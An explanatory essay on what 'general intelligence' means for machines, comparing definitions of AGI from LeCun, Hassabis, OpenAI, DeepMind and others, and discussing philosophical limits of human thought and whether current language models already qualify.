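# What "General Intelligence" Means for Machines

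## What is meant by general intelligence in a machine?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can handle a wide range of tasks, as people do, whereas a chess program or a spam filter handles only one. Companies such as OpenAI present it as the ultimate aim of AI research. People disagree about how wide the range must be. Some mean a machine that could learn anything a computer can compute, while others mean one that does most of the work people get paid for. A claim that AGI is close, already here, or impossible may therefore be true under one definition and false under another.

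### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, two prominent AI researchers disagreed publicly about whether general intelligence exists. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and called the concept "complete BS". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* covers both sides at length.

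LeCun objected that people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, although human intelligence is specialised. He had made the same point in an earlier talk in Paris, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes, where he called "AGI" a misnomer. On the podcast, he said of humans at chess, "We suck." Calculating a chess position means searching a tree of moves and replies that grows fast. With thirty legal moves in each position, two moves by each side give 30 × 30 × 30 × 30 = 810,000 lines of play. People lack the speed and memory to search them all. LeCun thinks that people who still feel their intelligence is general are judging by the problems that occur to them. Sullivan, in *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?*, quotes him as saying, "We're general in all of the problems that we can imagine," and there are many problems that people cannot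 imagine.

Hassabis answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which is the ability to do well across all computable environments (those that some step-by-step procedure could simulate). He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it is learning, but argued that generality concerns what a system can learn in principle. Given enough time, memory and data, the architecture of a general system can learn anything computable. He described both the human brain and AI foundation models (the large, broadly trained models behind today's chatbots) as "approximate Turing Machines". A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any procedure any computer can. On Hassabis's view, the world champion's imperfect play at chess is not evidence against human generality. He found it amazing that humans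 had invented chess at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

LeCun later remarked that the dispute was largely about vocabulary, and this seems mostly right. Both men accept that no finite mind does everything well. Their claims can both be correct, because LeCun measures people against every problem there is, with the memory and time they actually have, while Hassabis describes what the same brain could learn with unlimited memory and time.

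Part of the disagreement is substantive, though. A laptop with unlimited storage would also be a Turing machine, able to run any procedure someone supplies, but nobody thinks a blank laptop is generally intelligent. Hassabis makes a stronger claim about the brain, that it can *learn* anything computable, which means finding the right procedure from data. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, rejects the charge of confusion and says that humans have neither kind of intelligence. Even if the brain is roughly equivalent to a Turing machine, which the paper calls far from obvious, its finite memory, time and attention let it handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems".

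### Tasks, scope, learners and bias

Two terms make the positions easier to compare. A *task* is anything a system can do better or worse, if there is some way to tell which, such as playing chess, translating a letter or folding a shirt. The *scope* of a claim about generality is the set of tasks it covers. LeCun and Hassabis were both talking about a scope that includes everything computable, while most people who say "AGI" have a much smaller one in mind.

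A *learner* is any system, human or machine, that improves at a task through data, practice or instruction. Having a skill is different from being able to acquire it. For example, one person may speak Portuguese while another speaks none but would be fluent after a year in Lisbon. Which of them is better suited to a job that requires Portuguese depends on whether it starts tomorrow or next year. Definitions of AGI are similarly ambiguous about whether a machine must already have skills or be able to learn them.

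*Inductive bias* is the set of assumptions that make a learner prefer some explanations of its data to others. Suppose a learner sees the numbers 2, 4, 8 and has to predict the next. If it favours doubling, it will say 16. But the rule n² − n + 2 also gives 2, 4 and 8 for n = 1, 2 and 3, and its next value is 14. Because the data fit both rules, a learner that preferred neither could not choose a prediction. But a learner that always expects doubling will look clever when quantities double and slow when they don't. This is the basis of Hassabis's concession about finite systems and of a good part of LeCun's case that human intelligence is specialised.

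### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud first used "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in an article about military technologies, to describe systems that rival the human brain and can be used in nearly any operation that would otherwise need a human. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, independently came up with the same phrase in 2001, and Ben Goertzel used it as a book title. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, recounts this history. Under the definition in Goertzel's book, which already included learning, an AGI should be able to solve new problems that it "didn't know about at the time of their creation".

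The term "artificial general intelligence," or AGI, caught on as a protest meant to turn AI researchers' attention from single tasks back to the field's original goal. IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, had beaten Garry Kasparov but could do nothing else. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, said in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that some researchers thought their colleagues were too absorbed in single tasks and had lost sight of that goal, a broadly capable, humanlike machine.

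Joanna Bryson, a professor at the Hertie School in Berlin who was doing AI research at the time, remembers the label as "a pejorative". In her account, it arbitrarily split the field into people who openly wanted to build a machine that could do everything humans can and people whose narrower aims then looked frivolous. She points out that some of the narrow work, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped machine intelligence advance. Her complaint is fair, since DeepMind, whose leaders now defend the term, became famous for a program that played Go.

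The scope of the term has also narrowed over the years, which explains part of the apparent progress towards AGI. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and have a fight. Robots continued to struggle with doorknobs and laundry, and according to Mitchell the common definitions of AGI then dropped the physical world. The term came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

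### A map of the definitions

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of general intelligence along two axes. The first is whether the AI can already do tasks or can learn to do them. The second is the scope of those tasks: anything, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do.

The scope "anything" contains all the others, and "anything important that humans can do" lies inside all the others. "Anything important" and "anything humans can do" overlap, but neither contains the other. For example, predicting a protein's shape as accurately as the AI system AlphaFold does is important, but no unaided human can do it. Humans can hum a tune backwards, but doing so is rarely important.

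OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI by what a system can do, at the narrowest scope. It describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter does not specify whether "most" means more than half of hours, wages or kinds of job. It is also unclear whether physical labour counts, though OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, which suggests that it was not part of the plan. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* instead describes systems "generally smarter than humans", a phrase open to an objection from the psychologist Steven Pinker. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, Pinker finds most accounts of AGI circular or mystical. His example of circularity is "smarter than humans in every way", because it assumes we know what "smarter" means. When Altman (2026) restated the company's mission in *Our principles*,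 he kept the term AGI but did not define it.

Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed something similar in 2005. He wanted to replace the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation, with an "employment test". In the version that Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes, programs have to perform the jobs that humans ordinarily perform, and progress is measured by the fraction of jobs they do acceptably. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, notes that Nilsson then softened this to require only the potential to automate economically important jobs completely, whether or not anyone has done so. His test has much the same scope as OpenAI's definition, but it sets a lower bar, since acceptable work is enough, and the score is a matter of degree.

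*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, sets out the most detailed scheme. It rates systems separately on performance and generality. A system's level depends on the minimum performance it achieves on most tasks, so a machine can be brilliant at a few things and still rank low. The scheme compares machines with adults who have the relevant skill, so a machine's written English is compared only with that of fluent, literate English speakers.

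| Level | Minimum performance on most tasks in scope | Narrow example | General example, as of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| 2 Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3 Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4 Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
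| 5 Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold | None |

Level 0 is for things like calculators, which contain no AI. To count as general, a system must cover a wide range of non-physical tasks, "including metacognitive tasks like learning new skills". That clause makes the scheme hard to place on the map. The scheme is mainly about what a system can do, across roughly the range of human mental abilities, but it also requires the system to learn. Morris and colleagues also want the tests to use tasks that people value, which shifts the scope towards important tasks.

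Whether a machine counts as generally intelligent depends on the threshold chosen. On the scale proposed by Morris and colleagues, ChatGPT was already an "Emerging AGI" in 2023. They think most older definitions correspond to "Competent AGI", and they match OpenAI's threshold to "Exceptional AGI", two levels above "Competent".

Three hypothetical machines show how far apart these standards are. The contractor outperforms people at 60 per cent of all economically valuable work from the day it arrives, needs no supervision, and never learns anything new. The apprentice arrives unable to do anything useful, but with a month's teaching it reaches an ordinary worker's level in any job. The all-rounder exactly matches the median skilled adult on nearly every cognitive task, including learning.

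Only the contractor is AGI by OpenAI's definition, because the apprentice and the all-rounder only match ordinary workers. Morris and colleagues would call the all-rounder a Competent AGI but would not classify the contractor as general, since it cannot learn. The contractor would score somewhere above halfway on Nilsson's original test, and the apprentice would arguably pass the softened version from the start. The roboticist Murray Shanahan has defined AGI as AI that can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human. That definition excludes the contractor but includes the apprentice, even before it has done any work.

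The map below shows these definitions and three others: Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure of universal intelligence, François Chollet's measure of how efficiently a system acquires skills, and Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, the goal that Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with.

| Scope | Can do the tasks | Can learn to do the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Anything | Legg and Hutter | Hassabis, replying to LeCun |
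| Anything important | – | Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence |
| Anything humans can do | Morris and colleagues (with learning among the tasks); Hassabis, in an earlier definition | Shanahan; Chollet |
| Anything important that humans can do | OpenAI's charter; Nilsson | – |

Hassabis has meant two very different things by general intelligence. In the exchange with LeCun, he meant a system that could learn anything computable. In a definition that Goldfeder and colleagues quote, he meant one that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". The difference matters when he makes forecasts, such as his claim, reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* (2026), that AGI is possible within five years. His colleague Legg has been more careful with the term, saying that a "minimal AGI", able to handle many human cognitive tasks,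 could arrive as early as 2028.

The map has no axis for how *well* a system must perform, and definitions in the same cell can differ greatly on this. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists one that requires an AI to perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans, a much higher standard than the median adult. The levels of Morris and colleagues add this axis, but they divide breadth crudely, into narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose five grades of generality, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) traces their proposal to this objection. Morris and colleagues also don't say which tasks belong on the list, or how many of them separate a narrow system from a general one.

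"Important" also needs defining, since somebody has to decide what is important. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues that calling a range of abilities useful already assumes whom it is useful for and what for. Goldfeder and colleagues admit that they have not defined utility, and they leave others to choose between economic value, social agreement and other candidates. OpenAI's charter uses economic value, which excludes unpaid work such as raising one's own children, however much intelligence it takes.

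Goldfeder and colleagues think that nearly every existing definition fails. They say that doing anything at all is not feasible with finite resources, that benchmarks for "doing" grow without end, and that definitions tied to human abilities contradict themselves because human abilities are not general. This last objection is the weakest. "General" ordinarily means broad compared with something else, as with a general store, which doesn't stock everything. Human abilities are very broad compared with Deep Blue's. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the reply that their objection is mere semantics. They answer that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field, and that the belief in human generality has led researchers to aim at imitating humans, which is too small an ambition. They may be right about the ambition, but that is a reason to choose a different scope and doesn't show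 that the word is incoherent.

### How wide, and how alike?

All the definitions so far specify how wide a machine's scope must be, but that width doesn't determine whether the machines that meet a given standard would be alike. For example, a machine might count as general if it can do at least 60 of the 100 tasks on a list. One machine that does tasks 1 to 60 and another that does tasks 41 to 100 would both pass, with only 20 tasks in common. Any definition with "most" in it, including OpenAI's and that of Morris and colleagues, allows machines to differ this much.

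Requiring a machine to do all 100 would remove that difference but leave others. Burnell and colleagues propose to score systems on ten mental faculties, such as memory, reasoning and attention, and to compare each score with those of a broad sample of adults. Two machines could both beat the median adult on all ten, one with outstanding reasoning and barely above-average memory, the other with the reverse. Machines might also differ in what they aim at, attend to and choose to learn. Burnell and colleagues treat a system's tendencies as a separate subject from its abilities, and none of the definitions on the map covers tendencies.

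There is some reason to expect generally intelligent machines to differ from one another. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, agrees with LeCun that there is no such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural", but for a different reason. She argues that cognitive abilities can conflict. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly, and for the same reason they plan poorly for the long term. If she is right, and the same holds for machines, as she thinks it does, two builders could both achieve a broad range of abilities but settle such trade-offs differently. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, allows for this in his definition of AGI, which covers "any intelligence (there might be many)" that is flexible, resourceful and reliable enough to compare with human intelligence.

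Meeting any standard in the table, even the widest, would not settle whether a machine is conscious. The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind and understands things. Morris and colleagues set that claim aside and do not require consciousness for AGI, because scientists have no agreed way to test for it. Goldfeder and colleagues see a case for adding a third axis to their map, running from observable ability to subjective understanding, but leave it out for much the same reason.

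## What does "anything a human can conceive of" include?

People who find "anything computable" too wide a scope and "most paid work" too narrow may prefer something in between: a generally intelligent machine can do, or learn to do, anything a human can conceive of. But "conceive of" is vague, and the phrase could cover at least four sets of tasks:

1. Tasks that a human can *state*.
2. Tasks that a human understands well enough to *judge* whether someone has succeeded at them.
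3. Tasks that one human could *learn* with training.
4. Tasks that humanity has learned *collectively*, with tools and institutions.

The phrase could cover tasks a human can state, tasks whose results a human can judge, tasks a human can learn to do, or tasks humans can do collectively. These standards give different results for tasks such as playing perfect chess, deciding whether any given computer program will halt, playing the violin and designing an airliner.

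### Four tasks

A perfect chess player never makes a move that turns a won position into a drawn one, or a drawn position into a lost one. Under the rules, every game must eventually end, so from the starting position either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. Anyone who knows the rules can understand this, so people can state the task.

Judging success is harder. If a machine loses one game as White and another as Black, it isn't perfect, because the starting position can't be a forced loss for both sides. But people could never watch enough wins and draws to prove that it is perfect. No human could learn to play perfectly. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that even Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest player ever, is good only by human standards. Humanity as a whole hasn't learned perfect chess either. Programmers have worked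 out perfect play for positions with seven pieces or fewer, and a game starts with thirty-two.

The second task is the halting problem, which is to find a single method that correctly determines, for every program, whether it eventually stops or runs forever. For example, a program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop when it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. It would pass 4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3 and 8 = 3 + 5. Mathematicians have worked since 1742 on whether such a program would ever stop, under the name of Goldbach's conjecture.

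Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program would halt on that input. Suppose a program H could do this. A programmer could then use H to build another program, D, which takes the text of a program and uses H to check whether that program would halt if given its own text as input. If H answers "halts", D loops forever. If H answers "never halts", D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H answers, so H is wrong in either case and can't exist.

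The proof covers every machine that works by following a procedure, including every computer and every neural network that runs on one, however large. Some theorists have imagined physical devices that could compute more than a Turing machine can, but nobody has built one. A human can state the halting problem in a sentence, so under the stating standard no machine could ever count as generally intelligent, and no human would either.

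The halting problem has a right answer for every program, since each one either halts or doesn't. That makes it different from nonsense such as "name the largest whole number", which a defender might say a sensible standard would leave out. But no method can find the right answer for every program. People can confirm a machine's answer of "halts" if they see the program stop, but they can't confirm "never halts" just by waiting. Restricting the task to programs with a fixed amount of memory makes it solvable in principle, because such a program must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself. But a program with only 300 bits of memory has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the visible universe.

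Playing the violin is clearly something humans can conceive of. People can describe what it involves, most listeners can tell a tune from noise, and many people have learned to play. A machine that handles only text can't play the violin unless it is given robotic arms.

Designing an airliner is the reverse, because humanity can do it easily but no single person can. One engineer may know wings, another engines and another flight software, but none could learn the whole job to the standard a modern aircraft requires. Passengers can see that the aircraft flies, but it takes a large team of engineers, test pilots and inspectors to judge whether the wing will last for decades. The 747, which Hassabis cited in his reply to LeCun, was the work of many thousands of people together.

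| Task | Can a human state it? | Can a human judge success? | Could one human learn it? | Has humanity learned it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect chess | Yes | Can sometimes spot failure, can't confirm perfection | No | Only with seven pieces or fewer |
| Deciding whether any program halts | Yes | Only when the program stops | No | No, and no machine can |
| Playing the violin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
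| Designing an airliner | Yes | Only as part of a team | No | Yes |

The learning standard looks the most reasonable of the four, but it is ambiguous. Every instrument, language and trade could be learned by somebody, but that doesn't mean one person could learn them all. If a demanding skill takes ten years to master, a working life of sixty years has room for six. A machine that could learn every task that some human could learn, and keep all of those skills, would outdo every person who has ever lived. A machine that could learn any one of those tasks, but lost its old skill whenever it learned a new one, would be much weaker. Someone who defines AGI by what "a human" can learn should say which of these machines they mean.

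No single person meets the collective standard, not even Einstein, which makes it an awkward test of general intelligence. But it does matter for claims that AI is about to surpass human intelligence. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, argue that these claims are less convincing than they sound because human intelligence is social, embodied and collective, and doesn't operate mainly in isolated individuals. This is a good reason not to announce that a machine has surpassed humanity just because it can outperform each person individually.

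### Are some truths beyond human thought?

All four standards presuppose that a human can at least think of the task. Some philosophers believe that parts of reality are beyond human thought. McGinn's 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* makes the best-known case for this view. He calls a type of mind *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if the mind's ways of forming concepts can't enable it to grasp that property or theory.

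McGinn draws on the linguist Noam Chomsky, who distinguishes *problems*, which human minds are equipped in principle to solve, from *mysteries*, which systematically escape them. He also draws on the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who called a similar idea epistemic boundedness. The general biological argument is that minds, like bodies, are products of evolution and differ in what they can do. A monkey can think about things that a rat can't, and presumably no monkey can think about electrons. Electrons exist all the same, so a mind's inability to grasp something is no evidence that it isn't real. Human minds must also work by some set of principles, and McGinn says the claim that those principles allow a solution to every problem people can formulate is substantial and needs an argument.

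He also thinks that a mind could recognise a problem and be permanently unable to solve it. A creature that could form ideas only by copying what it had perceived, as David Hume believed humans do, could never form the concept of an atom. It could never explain the things that people explain with atoms, but it might still notice that those things needed explaining.

McGinn believes that humans are in this position with consciousness. Brains produce conscious experience, so some natural property of the brain must account for it. But introspection reveals only the experience, not how it depends on the brain, and he thinks that studying the brain from outside won't reveal the link either. He also argues from bats, which find their way by echolocation. He says humans can't form the concept of what that is like for the bat. If people had the true theory of how brains produce experience, they could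 use it to understand how a bat's brain produces a bat's experience. Since that would require the concept they can't form, it seems they can't have the theory.

I would perhaps put less weight on the bat example than McGinn does, because a general theory doesn't have to give us the concept of every experience it covers.

A colour-blind scientist can learn how eyes and brains tell red from green without ever seeing the difference. McGinn would answer that the scientist's theory leaves out what seeing red is like, but the dispute is about whether the true theory has to include that.

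Dennett (1991), in *The Brain and its Boundaries*, a scathing review of McGinn's book on consciousness, accepts that some phenomena might in principle be forever beyond human understanding, but denies that McGinn has found one. One of his objections is that McGinn underrates tools. Brains without pencil and paper probably couldn't grasp long division, let alone calculus, but people hand much of the work to tools they have made, the greatest of which is language. To find the limits of human thought, a philosopher would have to study brains together with the notations and computers they use, which keep improving.

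Dennett also finds the monkey example unconvincing. A monkey can't understand the answers about electrons, but it can't understand the questions either, so it "isn't baffled, not even a little bit". Humans understand the questions about consciousness quite well. He asks McGinn for one real creature that definitely understands a question but definitely can't understand the answer. McGinn's examples don't meet this challenge, since the perception-copying mind is imaginary and the young children he mentions can understand the answers when they grow up. The challenge may be unfair, though. A creature would need language to show that it understood a question, and humans are the only creatures anyone can interview, so there might be no example to find even if closure were common.

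Dennett's argument from language is weaker. He notes that Chomsky and Fodor both admire the human ability to understand an unlimited number of sentences, and asks why people can't then understand the sentences that best express the solution to the problem of consciousness. But anyone who knows English grammar can parse "the gauge group is non-abelian", and most of them don't know what it means. The solution might need words for concepts that people can't acquire, or it might be a billion pages long.

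The physicist David Deutsch is much more optimistic than Dennett. Deutsch (2011), in *The Beginning of Infinity*, is struck by the contrast between the enormous reach of the best scientific theories and the "precarious, local means" by which people create them. He regards humans as *universal explainers*, who can come to understand anything that can be explained. *David Deutsch's worldview*, a reader's set of notes, summarizes the claim as saying that only the laws of nature limit human reach, and that computation explains why. One way to fill in the argument is to start with a universal computer, which can imitate any other computer given enough time and memory. If explaining is a kind of computation, and a person with enough paper can carry out any computation, then no alien or machine could have an explanation that humans couldn't also work through. Humans might need more speed and memory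 than a brain has, but they can build machines that provide both.

But working through a computation isn't the same as understanding it. A patient clerk could carry out a chess program's instructions by hand and produce brilliant moves without knowing the rules of chess. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran writes that Turing had a clear idea of universality for computation, but that it isn't obvious he would have applied it to intelligence. A universal machine usually runs another machine's program far more slowly than the original does, and the intelligence may belong to the program rather than to the machine running it. Differences between people also count against Deutsch's view. Many people can't follow Einstein's explanations, and a mind that could explain a great deal but not everything seems possible.

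It is also unclear whether the universal explainer is a person or a civilisation. Berry (2011), reviewing *The Beginning of Infinity*, writes that Deutsch thinks the potential for unlimited creativity has arisen only once, at the end of a process that began in the Enlightenment. People had much the same brains long before that, so if this is right, the claim is partly about what humans can do with the right culture, and is closer to the collective standard than to the learning one.

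*Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) resolves some of this dispute by distinguishing the ability to *represent* a property, which means producing a true theory of it, from the ability to *grasp* that theory intuitively. People might have a true theory of something and never feel that it makes sense, and quantum physics may be an example. Physicists use it successfully every day, yet Dennett quotes Richard Feynman, who probably grasped it as well as anyone, as saying that nobody understands it. Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn tries to show that humans can't represent the truth about consciousness, but that his evidence, such as the feeling that one's head is spinning, concerns only intuitive grasp.

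The same distinction limits what Deutsch can claim. The computational argument gives reason to think that humans could write down and use any theory that a machine could, but not that they would find it illuminating or would have discovered it themselves, since carrying out a procedure is much easier than discovering one.

Vlerick and Boudry also set out conditions that distinguish cognitive closure from other limits. The obstacle must lie in the thinker's mind, and it must be permanent and complete. Nobody can observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe because of where humans are, and an alien genius in the same place would do no better. The halting problem doesn't meet the first condition either, because computers can't solve it any more than people can. It shows that some tasks are impossible, not that some minds can grasp truths that human minds can't.

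The case for closure makes it plausible that human thought has limits, and even Dennett allows that it might have them. Attempts to say where those limits lie are much less convincing.

### Does LeCun's argument show that the limits exist?

LeCun's argument that people only seem general to themselves, because they notice only the problems they can imagine, is similar to McGinn's. It explains how people could have large blind spots without knowing it. Creatures with no blind spots would feel general, but on LeCun's account so would creatures with enormous ones, because they wouldn't notice what they were missing. Feeling general is therefore not evidence either way. This undermines the claim that we are general because we feel general, but LeCun needs other evidence to show that humans are limited.

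In remarks that Sullivan quotes, he also says that there are "lots of mathematical arguments" for the existence of problems people can't imagine. Goldfeder and colleagues indicate what he has in mind when they say that humans can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of possible functions. A function here is a rule that gives an output for each input. For example, a rule might give a yes-or-no verdict for every possible set of answers to a checklist of yes-or-no questions. Three questions have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible sets of answers, and sixty have about a billion billion. If the verdicts follow no pattern, the only way to store the rule is to list them all. If a brain could store a million billion bits, it would be about a thousand times too small to hold a typical rule for a sixty-question checklist.

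This proves that limits exist, but they are limits of storage. Almost all the rules that don't fit are patternless lists, which contain nothing to understand. People can easily conceive of such a list in general terms, as in the last paragraph, even though no one could memorise it. Larger machines have the same kind of limit, only slightly higher. So the counting argument refutes the claim that humans can learn literally anything, but it gives no reason to believe that there are deep truths that humans can't grasp and a differently built mind would find easy.

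LeCun also concedes too much when he says that humans are general in all the problems they can imagine. They can imagine playing perfect chess and solving the halting problem, but they can't do either. Most of the well-established limits on human ability are ones that people have noticed. Goldfeder and colleagues mention echolocation, which people know about because they studied bats, and instruments have revealed the parts of the spectrum that human eyes miss. Some blind spots can therefore be found with outside help. *The limits of thought and the mind-body problem* raises the hope that people could also identify more of their limits from within, and then set aside the questions beyond them. The blind spots that would matter most to LeCun's argument are those that no instrument or theory will ever reveal, and there is no direct evidence for these.

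### Should a machine have to do what no human can?

It seems unfair to hold a machine to a standard that no human meets. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* as part of a larger argument that artificial general intelligence already exists. Their article, a comment piece in Nature by two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist, is about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots.

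They start from an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. No human has mastered every discipline, so they think it would be unfair to require a machine to match number theorists at number theory and physicists at physics. They add that people judge one another's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head, and that machines deserve the same treatment. They think there is no exact threshold, but that humans clearly have general intelligence and a pocket calculator, however good at sums, clearly doesn't.

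Chen and colleagues sort their evidence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The middle tier is gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They think the best LLMs have reached the lower two tiers, and they don't require machines to reach the highest because few humans ever do.

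The principle is good because it rules out the stating standard, which nothing can meet, and the collective standard, which no individual can meet. But removing unfair tests doesn't show whether LLMs pass the fair ones. The principle also assumes that humans are generally intelligent. The article mentions the view that general intelligence doesn't exist even in humans, calls it coherent and interesting, and sets it aside as too disconnected from most discussion of AI. Easwaran, in the comments on Daily Nous, identifies this as the important step. It leaves the article with no reply to LeCun, who holds that view.

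Several critics object to how the article treats the body. Chen and colleagues argue that requiring a general intelligence to have a body is anthropocentric, since people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. The philosopher Daniel Story replies on Daily Nous that their definition is itself anthropocentric, because it refers to what humans can do. Story argues that controlling one's movements is a core human ability, so an alien that lacked it might be intelligent without being generally intelligent in their sense. Another commenter there, Will Conner, adds that Hawking had a body and is a poor stand-in for a brain in a vat. Goldfeder and colleagues cite Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine has to make a cup of coffee in a kitchen it has never seen, as a reminder that language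 alone isn't enough.

Story has the stronger argument. The definition could cover only tasks that someone can do through a keyboard, which would exclude the violin and coffee examples. That definition would be usable, but it is narrower than "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do" suggests, at least if playing the violin is partly a cognitive task.

A reader of Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) argues that comparing AI systems with humans can be unfair to the humans. AI systems have huge memories, vast amounts of data and a great deal of electricity, and a human with similar resources could be expected to do at least as well. The reader likens ignoring this difference to firing a projectile from a cannon and claiming to have achieved flight because it keeps up with a bird, and suggests comparing a machine with a human who needs the same energy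 and space.

This seems too strict as a general rule. Someone who needs a contract translated doesn't care how much electricity the translator uses, unless it affects the price. But the reader is right that breadth means something different in the two cases. A person who can discuss law, medicine and physics at a high level must be very good at learning, because she had only one brain and a few decades to learn them. An LLM has trained on a large part of everything people have written, so the same breadth is weaker evidence that it would handle something new well. Chen and colleagues observe that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than LLMs provide. That may be reasonable, since we already have long experience of how other people learn.

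The philosopher Tim Maudlin takes a similar point further in a comment on Daily Nous. In principle, he says, a large enough look-up table could handle any task that someone can set through a keyboard. The table would list a sensible reply to every possible conversation, and nobody would call it intelligent. It would be absurdly large, since an alphabet of 30 characters allows 30¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10¹⁴⁷, messages of 100 characters. Maudlin replies that the size doesn't affect his conceptual point, which is that the right outputs don't guarantee intelligence, so it matters how a system produces them. He seems right. Requiring the machine to learn wouldn't rule out the table, because a long enough one would include conversations in which someone teaches it a new game. But for anyone interested in what machines can do, the table would still count as doing the tasks.

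Nature has published replies that also appeal to how the systems work. In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) argues that humans and LLMs shouldn't be compared by their outputs as if both were black boxes. Science doesn't yet fully understand how the human mind produces behaviour, whereas engineers designed LLMs to predict the next piece of text, and Vannacci thinks this known mechanism can explain what they do without supposing that they understand anything. He says that to establish AGI, someone would have to show that the known mechanism can't fully account for the system's behaviour. No machine could meet that standard, because every machine that engineers build works by some mechanism, and humans would fail it too if neuroscientists ever finished explaining the brain.

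Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue more carefully in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in Nature, that similar behaviour can come from very different processes, and that the difference shows up when conditions change. In a classic experiment, psychologists trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons went on to sort pictures they had never seen, but few would conclude that they can reason flexibly about people. In a study of how humans and LLMs rated the reliability of news sources, the two often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, humans tended to lower their confidence or hold back, while LLMs tended to give confident verdicts anyway.

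The dispute needs evidence like this, which identifies a difference that someone could test for, but such evidence can go out of date. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe the models of early 2026 and before as brittle and dependent on human help, and later models may not be. Their main complaint would still apply to better models. They say that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in the face of novelty, and that good scores on known tests, even many of them, don't establish it. That puts them closer to the learning standard, while most of the evidence in Chen and colleagues concerns what LLMs can already do. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosophy blog's reply to the same article, doubts that the question has one answer, because human-level intelligence is a loose collection of related abilities. On that view, machines already have it in one sense but not in another.

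### What could a machine learn that humans cannot conceive of?

Humans can conceive of some of what people call superhuman. In certain chess endgames with seven pieces, the stronger side needs more than 500 moves to force checkmate. Computers have found these moves, and people can replay them one at a time and check that each is legal, but even strong players often can't say what a particular move is for. In Vlerick and Boudry's terms, humans have the truth about these endgames but little intuitive grasp of it. A machine could likewise discover a scientific theory that is correct and usable but baffles everyone who uses it.

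If McGinn is right that minds differ in the concepts they can form, a machine might learn to track a property for which humans could never form a concept. People might still see the results, just as a monkey can see that a lamp is on without any notion of an electron. Suppose that a machine could forecast earthquakes a week ahead and nobody could understand how. Humans can both state and judge the task of forecasting earthquakes, so the machine would get credit for it under either of those standards.

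The harder case is a task whose aim is beyond human understanding, so nobody could set it or recognise success. Such tasks may exist, and defining general intelligence as the ability to do anything computable means including the computable ones.

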